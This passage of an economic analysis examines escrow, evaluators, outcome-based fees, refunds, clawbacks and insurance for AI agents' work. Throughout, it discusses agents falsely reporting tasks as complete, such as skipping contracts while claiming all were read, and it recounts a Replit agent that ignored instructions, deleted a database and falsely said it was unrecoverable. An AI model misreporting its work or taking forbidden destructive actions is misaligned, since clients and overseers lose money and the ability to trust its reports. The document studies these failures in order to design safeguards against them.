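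### Escrow and reputation in existing agent markets

Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol already holds fees in escrow for transactions between agents, using *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that move money when set conditions are met. The two agents record their agreement, and the protocol releases the fee after an evaluation phase compares the result with the agreed terms. According to Hua and colleagues, the protocol does not price the risk of failure or provide an underwriter, so a customer who has already accepted the work has no cover for later losses.

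An agent also needs a way to choose a reliable provider before it puts money into escrow. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, provides public registries for this purpose, including one of agents' identities and one of reviews from their customers. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every entry in these two registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found that most registered agents were placeholders and that many reviewers were *Sybils*, accounts that appear independent but act together.

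| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews after removing Sybils' reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

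ERC-8004 prevents an owner from reviewing an agent from the account that owns it, but the owner can open other accounts. Proof that the reviewer paid for a job is optional, and Xiong and colleagues found that few reviews included evidence of a real transaction. They also found that the scores measured different things and that a single extreme score could shift an agent's average.

Fake reviews would mislead underwriters as well as customers. If an underwriter used these records to estimate risk, a careless vendor could try to pass as a careful one and cut its customers' premium by more than $1,100 in the example above. Even at $0.055 each, 100 fake reviews would cost the vendor only $5.50. Genuine reviews can also mislead, because a satisfied client might leave one on the day it received the summary, two months before it learned about the missed clause.

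The standard also describes a third registry, for independent checks of agents' work. A checker could repeat the job with its own money at stake, or use cryptography or secure hardware to prove that a program ran as claimed. Such checks would address false completions more directly than reviews do, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of this registry on any of the three blockchains.

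### Who decides whether the work is done

The currency exchange is an easy case for an evaluator because a bank, which has no stake in the provider's fee, issues the receipt. In a contract review, the agent that did the work also writes the report. The parties could choose among several evaluators:

| Evaluator | What it would check | Would it notice the 130 unopened contracts? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
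| Client | The summary | Only if it also asked for the log | Can reject good work to avoid paying |
| Vendor's own software | The log | Yes | The vendor loses money by reporting the gap |
| Independent program | The log against the report | Yes | Cannot tell whether the agent understood a contract |
| Independent human reader | The contracts | Yes, by rereading them all | Costs about $2,000 |
| AI model | The log and the report | Usually | Misses some false reports and rejects some true ones |

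The client is a natural choice to evaluate the work but has a conflict of interest. If it could declare the work a failure on its own word, it could read the summary, note the renewal dates and take back its money. Fiverr discourages this by removing the client's right to use the work after a cancellation. That may protect a logo, which the client would have to display in public, but the client could still privately use the renewal dates it had read.

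An underwriter would be a poor evaluator for a similar reason, because it would have to pay the claim if it found that the work had failed. The Agentic Risk Standard makes the evaluator a separate role but leaves each market to choose who fills it. For this job, the best evaluator would probably be an independent program that compares the log with the report, with a person to hear appeals. The program would need a log that the vendor could not edit.

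Appeals matter because evaluators sometimes refuse payment for good work as well as miss false reports. Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of false reports and wrongly refuses payment on 5% of other jobs. Over 100 jobs by the careless agent, it would correctly refuse about 29 payments, miss 7 false reports and wrongly refuse 3 payments. Over 100 by the careful agent, it would correctly refuse 2 payments and wrongly refuse about 5. The careful agent's vendor would lose more money on good work than on false reports. A person could fix most of these wrongful refusals at low cost by checking the seven or so refused jobs.

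### How long to hold the money, and how much

Even a perfect evaluator may return the money too soon. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, a successful verdict releases the fee and the collateral, and the job then closes with no step for reopening it. If the evaluator approved the contract review on day 1, the client would have no fee or collateral left to claim on day 60. The signed agreement can set later deadlines, but that keeps the money locked up for longer.

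If the vendor could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, the wait would cost it the following amounts per job:

| Time locked | $500 fee | $6,500 collateral |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $2 | $25 |
| 60 days | $8 | $107 |
| 12 months | $50 | $650 |

Holding the collateral for a year would cover every annual renewal, but locking up $6,500 for that long would cost the vendor more than its fee. The collateral is this large because it is meant to help compensate the client, and it could be much smaller if it only had to make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting. The $650 penalty calculated earlier would be enough for that if the firm paid for partial work and caught a quarter of false reports. The vendor could then receive its $500 fee immediately, and pledging $650 for a year would cost it $65.

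A vendor with many customers could reduce the cost further by pledging one sum to cover them all. But a single fault could affect hundreds of jobs, and the first few claims could exhaust the pledge.

Another option, common in construction, is a *performance bond*. A surety, which is an insurer or similar company, promises to pay the customer if the contractor does not do the work. The contractor pays the surety a fee and usually must reimburse it for any claim. With a bond, a vendor could avoid locking up much of its cash and still have a reason to report honestly. The surety would have to be confident that the vendor could repay it, which could exclude the small vendors whose customers most need the protection.

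Escrow and collateral affect the developer only through the vendor's choice of model, because the vendor posts the collateral. With 14-day escrow, if the firm caught only 4% of false reports in time, switching from the careless agent's model to the careful one's would save the vendor about $6.70 per job in refunds. If the vendor instead pledged $650 for a year and the firm caught 25% of false reports, the switch would save the vendor about $54, which is more than the $40 the vendor pays the developer.

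## Outcome-based fees, refunds and clawback

With an outcome-based fee, the customer owes nothing until an evaluator records a success, whereas under escrow it pays before the work starts. Outcome-based fees are most common in customer support, where AI agents answer questions, cancel subscriptions and issue refunds. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used such fees, up from 18% six months earlier.

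In customer support, the deployer is the business with the support desk, and the user is the person asking for help. The deployer pays the vendor for each case the agent resolves, so how much it pays depends on what counts as "resolved".

### When a case counts as resolved

Intercom charges $0.99 when its agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. A conversation counts as resolved if the user confirms that the answer helped. Intercom also assumes a resolution if the user leaves after an answer without asking for more help, and charges even if the user left frustrated. It cancels the charge if the user later returns to the same conversation, even in another billing period. It charges nothing if Fin replies that it has no answer or if the user ignores a clarifying question.

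When a user asks for a person, some deployers have Fin collect details before it hands over the conversation. If the user stops responding at that point, Intercom still records a resolution and charges for it.

Salesforce began charging $2 per resolution for its Agentforce Help Agent in July 2026. Salesforce says it does not charge if the user gives negative feedback or asks for a person. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the full definition, which a Salesforce executive supplied. The conversation must have at least two turns, the user's last feedback must not be explicitly negative, and the user must either finish without going to a person or give explicitly positive feedback at the end. If the user goes silent, Salesforce treats the case as resolved after two hours of messaging or ten minutes on a call, so a user who closes the tab and goes to a competitor can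 count as a resolution.

Zendesk waits 72 hours for the user to follow up, then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the AI agent dealt with the request satisfactorily. If it did, Zendesk bills for the case as a "verified resolution". Otherwise the case is a "contained resolution" and is free, as are cases that end with a human agent. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* puts Zendesk's price at roughly $1.20 to $1.50 per verified resolution for customers that commit to a volume in advance.

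| | Intercom | Zendesk | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per resolution | $0.99 | About $1.20 to $1.50 | $2 |
| User goes silent after an answer | Resolved | Resolved if the AI judge agrees | Resolved after two or more turns |
| Who verifies | Nobody; Intercom applies fixed rules | Zendesk's language model | Nobody; Salesforce applies fixed rules |
| Waiting period | None stated | 72 hours | 2 hours for messages, 10 minutes for calls |
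| User reopens the case later | Charge cancelled if in the same conversation | No refund rule stated | No refund rule stated |

None of these definitions requires anyone to check whether the user's problem has gone away. Intercom's refund rule is the most generous because it has no stated deadline, but whether the refund applies depends on how the user comes back. In a 2026 forum thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker points out that a user who emails or phones three days later starts a new conversation, so Intercom does not cancel the first charge.

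Nobody in the thread knew how often false resolutions happen. One participant had audited a support desk with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful in which Fin recorded a resolution while the user was still struggling. The participant blamed most of those on users not following good advice. The evidence is weak in both directions, because the audit covered only one company and some of the people warning about false resolutions were building products to detect them.

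### Zendesk's AI judge

According to Zendesk's guide, the AI check happens after 72 hours without a follow-up, whereas TNW reports that it happens within 72 hours of the conversation. Zendesk already used AI evaluation under the pricing it introduced in August 2024, although TNW describes the check as a change made in May 2026. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) also tells customers that they will "continue" to pay only for verified resolutions.

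But the published test has become stricter. The earlier guide required the AI to confirm that the agent's response was relevant, while the current one requires a satisfactory resolution. Zendesk also changed the success rate it shows to deployers, which now counts contained resolutions as well as verified ones. If 50 of 100 conversations end in verified resolutions and another 20 in contained ones, the rate rises from 50% to 70%, although the agent's work and the bill are the same.

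Atlassian, another software company, also uses an AI judge to count resolutions. Its *About customer service agent resolutions* excludes any conversation in which the agent says it cannot help.

An AI judge can catch an answer that obviously missed the question, but Zendesk's judge evaluates only the text of the conversation, which may not show whether an action worked. If the agent writes "your refund is on its way" and the payment fails, the text still looks like a success. The judges that Advani tested also tended to accept confident language. A participant in the Intercom thread suggests comparing each promised refund with the payment system's record, which would catch such false completions.

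Zendesk also has a conflict of interest, because it runs the judge and earns money when the judge approves a case. There is no evidence that this conflict has made the judge lenient. Since 2026, Zendesk has shown deployers which tickets it counted as resolutions and has kept those records for up to two years, so a deployer can check a sample (Zendesk, 2026). Salesforce offers session counts and transcripts when a customer disputes a bill. According to Martin, these serve to show that Salesforce applied its rules correctly, which would not help a deployer who objects that the rules count silence as success.

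Mansfield, a consultant who helps companies negotiate with Salesforce, advises them to define a resolution in the order, along with rules for disputes, billing checks and a remedy if the reported rate looks wrong. Salesforce sells resolutions in prepaid packs of at least 1,000. At the list price, a new customer would pay at least $2,000 before the agent had resolved anything, so if it disputed the count, it would have to recover money it had already paid.

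### Why these fees can reward a false "done"

TNW argues that outcome-based fees move the cost of failed attempts from the customer to the vendor. This is true when the evaluator records a failure. But when an agent falsely reports success and the evaluator accepts it, the customer pays the fee and bears any further loss.

Fin's average resolution rate was 67% in March 2026, according to Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026). At that rate, Intercom would collect $66.33 for 100 conversations, or $0.99 for each of 67 recorded resolutions. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of those resolutions were false. If Fin had recorded those ten as unresolved, Intercom would have collected $56.43. If a quarter of the ten users came back to the same conversation, Intercom would cancel about $2.48 in charges and keep about $7.43 from false resolutions.

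A refund alone does not remove this gain, because an admitted failure earns nothing. Under the condition for honest reporting set out earlier, a vendor with a 25% chance of being caught would have to give up $3.96, four times its fee, for each false resolution that users exposed.

Intercom has reduced the incentive to report a handover as a resolution in some cases. Since March 2026 it has charged $0.99, the same as for a claimed resolution, when Fin follows a procedure that the deployer designed to end with a handover to a person. Intercom's stated reason was that Fin often does useful work before a handover, such as gathering account details. The charge does not apply when Fin hands over a case because the user is frustrated or because Fin cannot find an answer, which is when the vendor has most to gain from a false report.

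Paying for handovers has its own risk, since a vendor could profit by handing over easy cases. Intercom limits this risk by charging only for handovers that the deployer has configured.

The fee is also small compared with what a false report can cost. If an agent falsely tells a user that it has cancelled a $50-a-month subscription, the user keeps paying $50 a month, while the vendor risks a fee of $0.99 or $2. If the vendor in the worked example charged its $500 only for a completed review, the false report would still trigger the fee. Returning the $500 on day 60 would not reduce the $40,000 loss.

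*OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* (The Information, late August 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun offering some major customers outcome-based fees for tasks such as handling support requests. OpenAI had not announced the offer, and the terms are not public. In November, The Information reported that Ode, an Anthropic venture backed by private equity firms, was also pushing to be paid for results.

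These reports matter because developers usually charge for the amount of computing a customer uses. The developer in the worked example earns $40 whether the agent reports 270 contracts or 400. Under an outcome-based fee, the developer would earn nothing for the honest report and a full fee for the false one, unless the evaluator could tell them apart. Such a fee would reward a developer for finishing more jobs, but with a poor evaluator the developer could also profit from agents that only sound as if they have finished.

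The fee for each success must also cover the cost of failed attempts. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom set its price at $0.99 per resolution while expecting each one to cost it $1.21, and that its margins later improved. A vendor losing money on each success would be under particular pressure to count as many successes as possible, or at least to avoid scrutinizing doubtful ones.

### Recovering money already paid

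A customer who discovers a false completion after paying has several possible ways to recover the fee:

| Route | What triggers it | Time limit | Proof needed | If the seller is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary refund | Seller's decision | None | Whatever persuades the seller | Customer probably gets nothing |
| Contractual clawback | Event named in the contract | Set by the contract | Evidence of that event, such as the log | Customer joins the other unsecured creditors |
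| Holdback | Fault found before release | End of the holdback period | Enough to justify keeping the money | Customer already has the money |
| Card chargeback | Service missing or not as described | Usually 120 days | Documents for the customer's bank | Seller's bank normally pays |

A *chargeback* reverses a card payment through the banks. The card networks' rules are separate from the US consumer law described earlier and cover many business cards. Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days from the payment or the expected delivery, so a client that had paid the review firm by card could still file on day 60. The client would normally have to ask the firm for a refund first. The firm could submit its finished summary as proof that it did the work, and the client would need the log to rebut that. The chargeback could recover the $2,000 fee but none of the $40,000.

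Card payments protect customers well against a seller's insolvency, because the seller's bank has to cover a valid chargeback that the seller cannot pay. The bank may demand a reserve from sellers it considers risky. A contractual clawback gives weaker protection, because a vendor that promised to return every fee may have spent the money by the time customers ask for it.

A holdback avoids this problem for the part of the fee the customer keeps, but the vendor may lose that money if the customer becomes insolvent. When the British construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, subcontractors became unsecured creditors for the money it was holding back from them. A holdback also means that the vendor, rather than the customer, must pursue the money, so some customers may invent complaints to avoid paying the last instalment. A contract can discourage this by requiring the customer to identify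 the mismatch between the report and the log.

Voluntary refunds can be quick, but they depend on the seller's goodwill and perhaps on publicity. In July 2025 an AI agent sold by the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had ignored repeated instructions to stop changing the code.

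The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data. The deletion was an unauthorised act, and the agent's later statement was a false report. If Lemkin had believed it, a recoverable mistake might have become a permanent loss, as happened in the worked example.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the company would refund Lemkin "for the trouble", according to NDTV. SFist (2025) also reports the offer. SaaStr's own account discusses Replit's technical fixes but does not mention a payment, and there appears to be no public confirmation that Lemkin received one. Any refund was probably small, since the headline of Danshyna's *The developer paid $600 for a web coding service* (2025) puts his spending at $600.

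Less prominent customers may be treated differently. In a thread on Replit's forum, *Where is the refund policy for bugs the agent creates*, a user complains of being "stonewalled" after asking for compensation for three days of downtime. This is one person's account, but it illustrates why refunds are weak protection when the vendor is free to refuse them.

### How expected refunds affect revenue

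A vendor that expects to return some fees cannot count all of them as revenue. Under the US accounting standard, ASC 606, a fee that depends on a future event is *variable consideration*. The vendor estimates how much it will keep and records only as much revenue as it can while it remains "probable" that no significant part will have to be reversed. The international standard, IFRS 15, raises this threshold to "highly probable". The vendor records money it has received but expects to return as a refund liability.

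Suppose the vendor sells 100 contract reviews at $500 each and promises to refund the fee for any false report. With the careless agent from the earlier examples, 36 reports are false. If customers prove a quarter of those false, the vendor expects to refund nine fees, or $4,500, and can book at most $45,500 of the $50,000 as revenue. With the careful agent, only 2.5% of reports are false, and expected refunds fall to about $313.

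This gives managers who care about reported revenue a reason to prefer the careful agent. But the estimate covers only expected refunds, and not every false report leads to a refund. If customers proved only 5% of the false reports, the vendor would expect to refund $900 and could book $49,100, even though more than a third of its reports were false. Poor detection therefore lets the vendor report more revenue as well as keep fees for false reports.

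The rules are stricter when a vendor has little experience to base an estimate on or when refunds remain possible for a long time. A start-up with a new agent and a twelve-month refund promise might have to wait before booking part of its fees. It could avoid much of this delay by offering only to redo faulty work, because accountants usually record such a warranty as a cost rather than a reduction in revenue. This gives the vendor another reason to prefer redoing the work, which already costs it far less than a refund.

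### What executives did after clawbacks

The best evidence on how clawback changes behaviour comes from executive pay. Many US companies voluntarily adopted clawback policies in the 2000s, typically letting them recover bonuses if they later had to publish corrected accounts (a restatement). A 2022 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to recover excess incentive pay for the three years before a restatement, whether or not the executive was at fault.

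Early studies of clawbacks looked encouraging. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that companies restated their accounts less often after adopting a clawback and that their auditors charged lower fees. *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin, 2013) found that companies with a new clawback became less likely to meet or beat earnings targets by a narrow margin, which is a common sign of manipulation. Investors also reacted more strongly to these companies' reported earnings, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

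A later study, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015), complicates this picture by examining how managers switch between two ways of raising reported profits after their companies adopt clawbacks. Managers can change accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or change the business itself, for example by cutting research spending. An auditor can challenge an unrealistic estimate and force a restatement, which can trigger a clawback. Cutting research may be bad for the company, but the accounts record it correctly, so it does not trigger a clawback.

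The study compared adopting companies with similar companies that had no clawback. Adopters manipulated accounting estimates less but made more of these real changes, and total manipulation did not fall. Their profits and share prices improved at first, but the trend reversed after three years.

Clawbacks may also discourage the restatements that trigger them. Pyzoha (2015), in *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, ran an experiment with financial executives and found that those with more incentive pay at stake could be less willing to accept an auditor's proposed restatement, particularly when they thought the auditor was of lower quality. Some of the decline in restatements under clawbacks may therefore reflect resistance to admitting errors.

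These companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so they may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the results suggest that vendors facing a clawback might shift to behaviour that does not trigger it, such as having agents read only one line of each file or write vaguer reports. The draft report warranty guards against both by requiring a list of every file the agent did not read in full. Pyzoha's experiment also suggests that the vendor should not decide whether the trigger has occurred.

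### Buying back misdescribed mortgages

The market for US mortgage securities tested clawback on a much larger scale. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The sellers made promises about the loans, for example that the borrower lived in the house or that the property had no undisclosed second mortgage. If a false promise materially harmed the investors, the seller usually had to fix the problem or buy back the loan for the unpaid balance plus interest.

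This duty did not prevent false descriptions. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) compared loan descriptions with credit records and found that about one description in ten concealed a second mortgage or misstated whether the owner lived in the property. Borrowers fell behind on these loans over 60% more often than on similar loans. Investors could not easily see the misstatements, and few had reason to look for them while house prices were rising.

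Enforcement recovered large sums from solvent sellers. In January 2013 Bank of America agreed to pay Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company, $3.55 billion in cash and to buy back loans for $6.75 billion. But many smaller lenders had already failed. New Century, a large lender to borrowers with poor credit, announced in February 2007 that it had understated the cost of buying back loans and would restate its accounts. It filed for bankruptcy two months later. It had reported profits on loans that it would have to take back, which the accounting limit on expected refunds is meant to prevent.

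Investors who waited could also lose the right to sue. *ACE Securities v. DB Structured Products* (2015), decided by New York's highest court, concerned loans that DB Structured Products had sold with promises dated 28 March 2006. New York allows six years to sue for breach of contract, and two investors sued on the last possible day, 28 March 2012. They argued that the time limit had started only when the seller failed to buy back the bad loans.

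The court disagreed. The descriptions were either true or false when the seller made them, so the claim arose on that date. The duty to buy back was a remedy for the false promise, and failing to perform it was not a new breach. The investors had also sued before the end of the period the contract allowed for correcting or buying back the loans. The six years had passed by the time the trustee, the bank acting for all the investors, took over the case.

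In *Deutsche Bank v. Flagstar* (2018), the same court refused to enforce a clause that would have delayed the start of the time limit until the false description was discovered and a remedy demanded. In *U.S. Bank v. DLJ Mortgage Capital* (2022), it held that the contract at issue required a notice identifying each defective loan before suit. Investors with thousands of loans therefore had to examine each one early.

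By the same reasoning, the limitations period for a false completion under New York law would probably start when the agent delivers its report, because that is when the vendor breaks its promise of a true report. Six years is ample for a claim on day 60. The greater risks to the firm are a shorter period in the contract and a notice clause that requires it to identify the unread contracts. The firm could identify them quickly from the log, whereas mortgage investors often had to obtain and reread each loan file.

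A duty to buy back a loan compensates a mortgage investor much better than a refund compensates the review client. The investor's main loss is the price of the loan, and the buy-back returns most of that. The client's main loss is twenty times the fee it paid, so a refund covers at most a twentieth of it.

### A refund and a holdback in the worked example

Suppose the client withholds 20% of the firm's fee, or $400, for 90 days, and the firm withholds $100 of the vendor's fee on the same terms. The missed clause is discovered on day 60, so both can keep the money they withheld. The table compares this with a full refund and assumes nobody pays for the $40,000 loss itself.

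| Arrangement | Client | Firm | Vendor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | −$42,000 | +$1,500 | +$460 | +$40 |
| 20% holdback in both contracts | −$41,600 | +$1,200 | +$360 | +$40 |
| Full refund from the firm only | −$40,000 | −$500 | +$460 | +$40 |
| Full refund in both contracts | −$40,000 | $0 | −$40 | +$40 |

If the contracts combine the two, the client already holds $400 of its refund and must recover only $1,600 from the firm. If the firm is insolvent, the client may get no more than the $400. The third row is the most likely result for a firm that promises refunds to its own clients but buys an agent under standard terms. In that case the firm loses $500 while the vendor keeps its whole profit.

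A 90-day holdback, like the 90-day warranty, would expire before most annual notice deadlines. The firm could make the holdback more useful by releasing the money only after comparing the log with the report.

At the 10% return assumed earlier, waiting 90 days for the $100 holdback would cost the vendor only about $2.50. But a holdback that small gives the vendor little reason to report honestly. Even if the firm paid for partial work, the vendor would earn $162.50 more from a false report than from an honest one. To offset that gain, the holdback would have to be at least $162.50, or 32.5% of the fee, even if the firm caught every false report.

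Full refunds also give the vendor a stronger reason to choose a more honest model. With a 25% detection probability, switching from the careless agent's model to the careful one's would save the vendor about $8 per job if it forfeits only holdbacks, or about $42 if it gives full refunds. A vendor that gives full refunds could therefore afford to pay the developer about twice its present $40 for the more honest model.

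## Insurance against an agent's false work

A refund returns at most the fee, while insurance could also pay for the $40,000 loss. But the policies the firm and the vendor already hold may not cover completed work that later proves false. Several policies written for AI pay only when a system misses an agreed performance target.

Most of these policies are *liability insurance*, which pays what the policyholder legally owes someone else, so the client cannot claim on its own policy for a missed renewal. It has to claim against the firm or the vendor, whose insurer pays only if that company is liable. A disclaimer that limits the vendor's liability therefore also limits what the vendor's insurer has to pay.

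### Policies the companies already hold

| Policy | What it normally covers | Main obstacle in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability (firm) | Careless professional work | An AI exclusion, or a claim that arrives too late |
| Technology errors and omissions (vendor) | Failures of technology products and services | The vendor's contract leaves it owing little or nothing |
| Cyber (either company) | Hacking, data breaches and some outages | No security failure occurred |
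| General liability (either company) | Injury, property damage and some advertising claims | The loss is purely financial |

The firm's professional liability policy fits best. The client complains that the firm it hired missed a renewal clause, which is an ordinary negligence claim whether a paralegal or an agent did the reading. The insurer Chubb expects many AI incidents to lead to familiar claims like this one, including for negligent advice.

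Suppose the firm owes the full $40,000 and its policy has a $10,000 deductible, the part of a claim that the policyholder pays itself. The insurer pays $30,000 and can then pursue the vendor in the firm's place, but the firm's contract with the vendor limits the insurer's recovery to $6,000. If the firm had capped its own liability at its $2,000 fee, the claim would fall below the deductible. The firm would pay the $2,000, the insurer would pay nothing, and the client would bear the other $38,000.

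The vendor's technology errors and omissions (E&O) policy may not cover the report warranty drafted earlier. The warranty is a liability the vendor takes on by contract, and these policies typically exclude such liabilities, according to Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance*. Armilla sells alternative coverage, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but a vendor should still ask its insurer about the exclusion before promising anything beyond its standard terms.

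Late discovery can also leave the firm without coverage. E&O policies are usually *claims-made*, as the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains in an interview for *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026). A claim therefore falls under the policy in force when the client makes it, even if the firm did the work under an earlier one. If the firm's policy renewed on day 30 with a new AI exclusion, that exclusion could rule out coverage for a claim made on day 60. A new insurer may also set a *retroactive date* and refuse claims about anything the firm did before it.

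Halbreich also writes that insurers can treat a company's answers about AI governance as warranties and use them to deny a claim. If a firm wrote on its application that a person checks every agent's report, the insurer could deny a claim over a false report that nobody had checked.

Proving fraud was the firm's best way to recover more than the vendor's $6,000 liability cap, but insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate falsehoods. If the firm proved that the vendor knew its agent invented reports, it could win a $40,000 judgment that the vendor's insurance would no longer cover, though it might have otherwise.

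### How far AI exclusions have spread

Insurers call a policy *silent* on AI if it neither includes nor excludes AI losses. A study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in policies that were not designed to cover agents, as reported in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). Silence can favour the policyholder, because a policy that covers careless professional work without mentioning AI may well cover an agent's careless work.

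Some insurers have started to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI risks explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which publishes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which would not have covered the missed renewal anyway. W. R. Berkley's exclusion, filed in late 2025, matters more to the firm because it extends to E&O. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that it excludes 39 of the 55 AI threats they catalogued. On a narrow reading, the Verisk wording excludes three. Other insurers, including AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial, have also filed exclusions.

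A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many customers have it in their policies. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis that during 2025 professional liability insurers moved from policies that did not mention AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions. Armilla states that most exclusions are not yet in force, even though it would gain from their widespread use. Neither source gives the share of policies affected.

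Leung and colleagues compared the 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the combinations on which insurers had taken a public position, they offered cover for 53%, were silent on 28% and excluded 20%. These figures are based on insurers' public statements, often marketing, and do not predict which claims insurers will pay.

News reports from late 2026 concentrate on agents that break into systems or spend money. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes insurers trying to decide whether an autonomous AI fits their definition of an attacker and who is liable for its actions. In November, the broker Lockton warned that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, 2026). Lockton's concern also applies when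 an agent falsely reports that work is complete, because the person responsible for checking the work may believe the report and not check.

### Policies written for AI

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that vendors can use its aiSure cover to back a guarantee to customers, while companies that use AI can insure their own losses. The cover does not require anyone to be legally liable, so the vendor's general disclaimer would not necessarily defeat a claim.

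The insurer Mosaic sells aiSure cover with targets written into each policy. Examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* include detecting 98% of fraudulent transactions and estimating a property's value within 10% of its sale price.

Armilla, a Toronto company that arranges cover on behalf of insurers, offers a warranty and liability insurance. Under One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), the customer pays 3% to 5% of its subscription for the warranty. In the worked example, the firm would pay $180 to $300 a year for at most $6,000 of cover, equal to the vendor's liability cap. The warranty excludes changes to the model that alter its tested performance, so an update could end the protection just when the firm needed it.

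The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) connects insurance to its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. The voice AI company ElevenLabs obtained the first policy backed by this standard in February 2026, after its agents went through 5,835 tests. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* gives the maximum cover as $50 million. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) instead proposes building insurers into collateral systems for agents.

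| Cover | Who buys it | What triggers payment | Limit | Testing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure through Mosaic | Vendors | The AI misses an agreed accuracy target | €15 million | Past predictions compared with outcomes |
| Armilla warranty, 2024 sample | Customers of the vendor | The model misses a tested metric and the vendor does not fix it in time | Annual cost of the model | Assessment costing $10,000 to $20,000, which customers can share |
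| Armilla liability insurance | Vendors and deployers | A third party claims for losses from AI errors or agent mistakes | $25 million in total, $5 million per model | Technical review of each system |
| Cover tied to AIUC-1 | Vendors, to protect themselves and their customers | An agent fails in a way the policy covers | $50 million | Audit and adversarial tests, with retests every quarter |

### Whether a false report triggers payment

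None of these insurers' public descriptions specifically lists a false report of completion as a trigger for payment. Under a performance policy, payment depends on the guaranteed target. Suppose the vendor guarantees that its agent will find 80% of renewal clauses over a year, and the agent normally finds 83%. If it skips 130 of 400 contracts in one job out of 100, its annual average falls only to about 82.7%, which is still above the target, so the insurer owes nothing for the client's $40,000 loss. If the agent did this in 36 of the 100 jobs, the average would fall to about 73% and trigger payment. Such a policy therefore protects much better against frequent skipping than against a single costly failure.

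Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* comes closer. It covers third parties' financial losses from inaccurate outputs, as well as claims over agents' "failures to escalate". An agent that leaves 130 contracts unread and tells nobody has arguably failed to escalate. However, in Armilla's own example, an agent sends orders to the wrong suppliers and also falls below an accuracy metric named in the policy. The firm would want to know whether every claim requires such a metric.

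ElevenLabs cites incorrect information given to a customer as an example of an insurable risk, and an agent's false report of "All 400 contracts read" is incorrect information. But the AIUC-1 tests may not measure how often an agent makes such statements. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the standard's reliability requirements concern hallucinations and unsafe tool calls. A test for unsafe calls could easily miss an agent that never made the call to open a file.

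The AIUC-1 standard does help produce the right evidence. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* recommends relying on records of an agent's actions and treating the model's own summaries as unverified. It also lists tool-call records among the standard's controls. An auditor could use those records to check a sample of completion reports at little extra cost.

A vendor could also ask for a performance policy with a target for honest reporting, such as 99% of reports matching the log. Mosaic needs historical data before it offers cover, and the vendor would already have it in old logs and reports. A target for finding every important clause would be much harder to insure, because someone would have to reread the contracts to measure it.

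Another option is *parametric* insurance, which pays a preset amount when a specified event occurs. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, reports that some insurers are experimenting with it for AI failures. A policy could pay $2,000 whenever the log contradicts the report, and the customer would not have to prove what the unread contracts cost. This would give customers a reason to look at the logs.

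### The price of covering a false report

An insurer could set the premium for each job as

premium = p · q · L · (1 + λ)

Here p is the rate of false completion, q the chance that a false completion leads to a claim the insurer must pay, L the average size of that claim, and λ the loading, as in the escrow example. The table uses the firm's $40,000 exposure and a loading of 50%, and ignores the deductible.

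| False completion rate (p) | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1.50 | $15 | $150 |
| 6% | $3.60 | $36 | $360 |
| 36% | $21.60 | $216 | $2,160 |

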